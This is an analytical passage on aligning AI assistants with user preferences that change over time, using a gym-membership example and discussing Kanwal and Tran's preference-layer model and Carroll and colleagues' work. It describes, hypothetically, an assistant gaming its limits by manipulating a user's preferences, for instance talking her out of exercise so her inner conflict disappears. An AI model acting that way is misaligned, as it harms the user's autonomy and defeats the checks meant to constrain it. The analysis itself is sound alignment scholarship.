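Under a norm for assistants that handle money, Nora's assistant might have to warn her before every renewal, show her how often she has been, and carry out whatever she decides. It would not need to know whether her morning or her evening outlook is the real one, which is the proposal's main advantage over any method that has to settle that question first.

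But norms usually leave room for discretion. The assistant still has to decide whether to send the warning at eight in the morning or nine at night, and Nora may answer differently at each time. To be useful in its role, it also has to learn some of what she likes, so it still faces a smaller version of the problem of inferring preferences. Pharmacists have a long professional history to draw on, while a general-purpose assistant may act as a secretary, a tutor and a friend within an hour. And the people who negotiate its norms will, like raters, give answers that depend on how someone asks them.

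Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that all such proposals leave out the assistant's own influence on Nora. They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. All of them can change, partly through contact with technology. If *x* is the state of the world, *θ* her preferences, *b* her beliefs (not her reliability, as earlier), *a* the system's action and *m* the way it presents things, then the next state depends on all five:

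(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ *P*(· | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, *θ* stays fixed and outside the formula. Here the assistant can change *θ*, so it could do well either by satisfying Nora's preferences or by changing them to match what it gives her. Kanwal and Tran therefore let the assistant pursue its best estimate of her well-being only within limits. One limit caps how much conflict between her layers of preference may build up over time, and another caps how much she would object, at the end of the period, to how things had gone.

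Each limit has a loophole. The assistant could end the conflict between what Nora plans and what she does in the evenings by persuading her to give up exercise. By December she might be content and, looking back, would approve of the whole year. Further limits on manipulation are meant to prevent this, but whether they do depends on which changes count as manipulation. The proposal also requires measuring her inner conflict and future regret. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch and suggest several ways to measure conflict, which may give different results.

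Kanwal and Tran developed their proposal partly in response to Micah Carroll and colleagues, who had modelled preferences that change under an AI system's influence. Carroll and colleagues found that existing methods implicitly favour a person's preferences at different times. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the early preferences that appear in her demonstrations, RLHF on her judgement after an interaction, and engagement-based algorithms on what she wants at the moment. One safe standard would allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences she might come to have. Kanwal and Tran reply that a system following this standard would often do nothing.

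Bernheim and Rangel's rule has a similar weakness, since it often gives no ranking. But the assistant can't stay neutral by doing nothing about Nora's contract, because the club would then renew her membership and charge her card.
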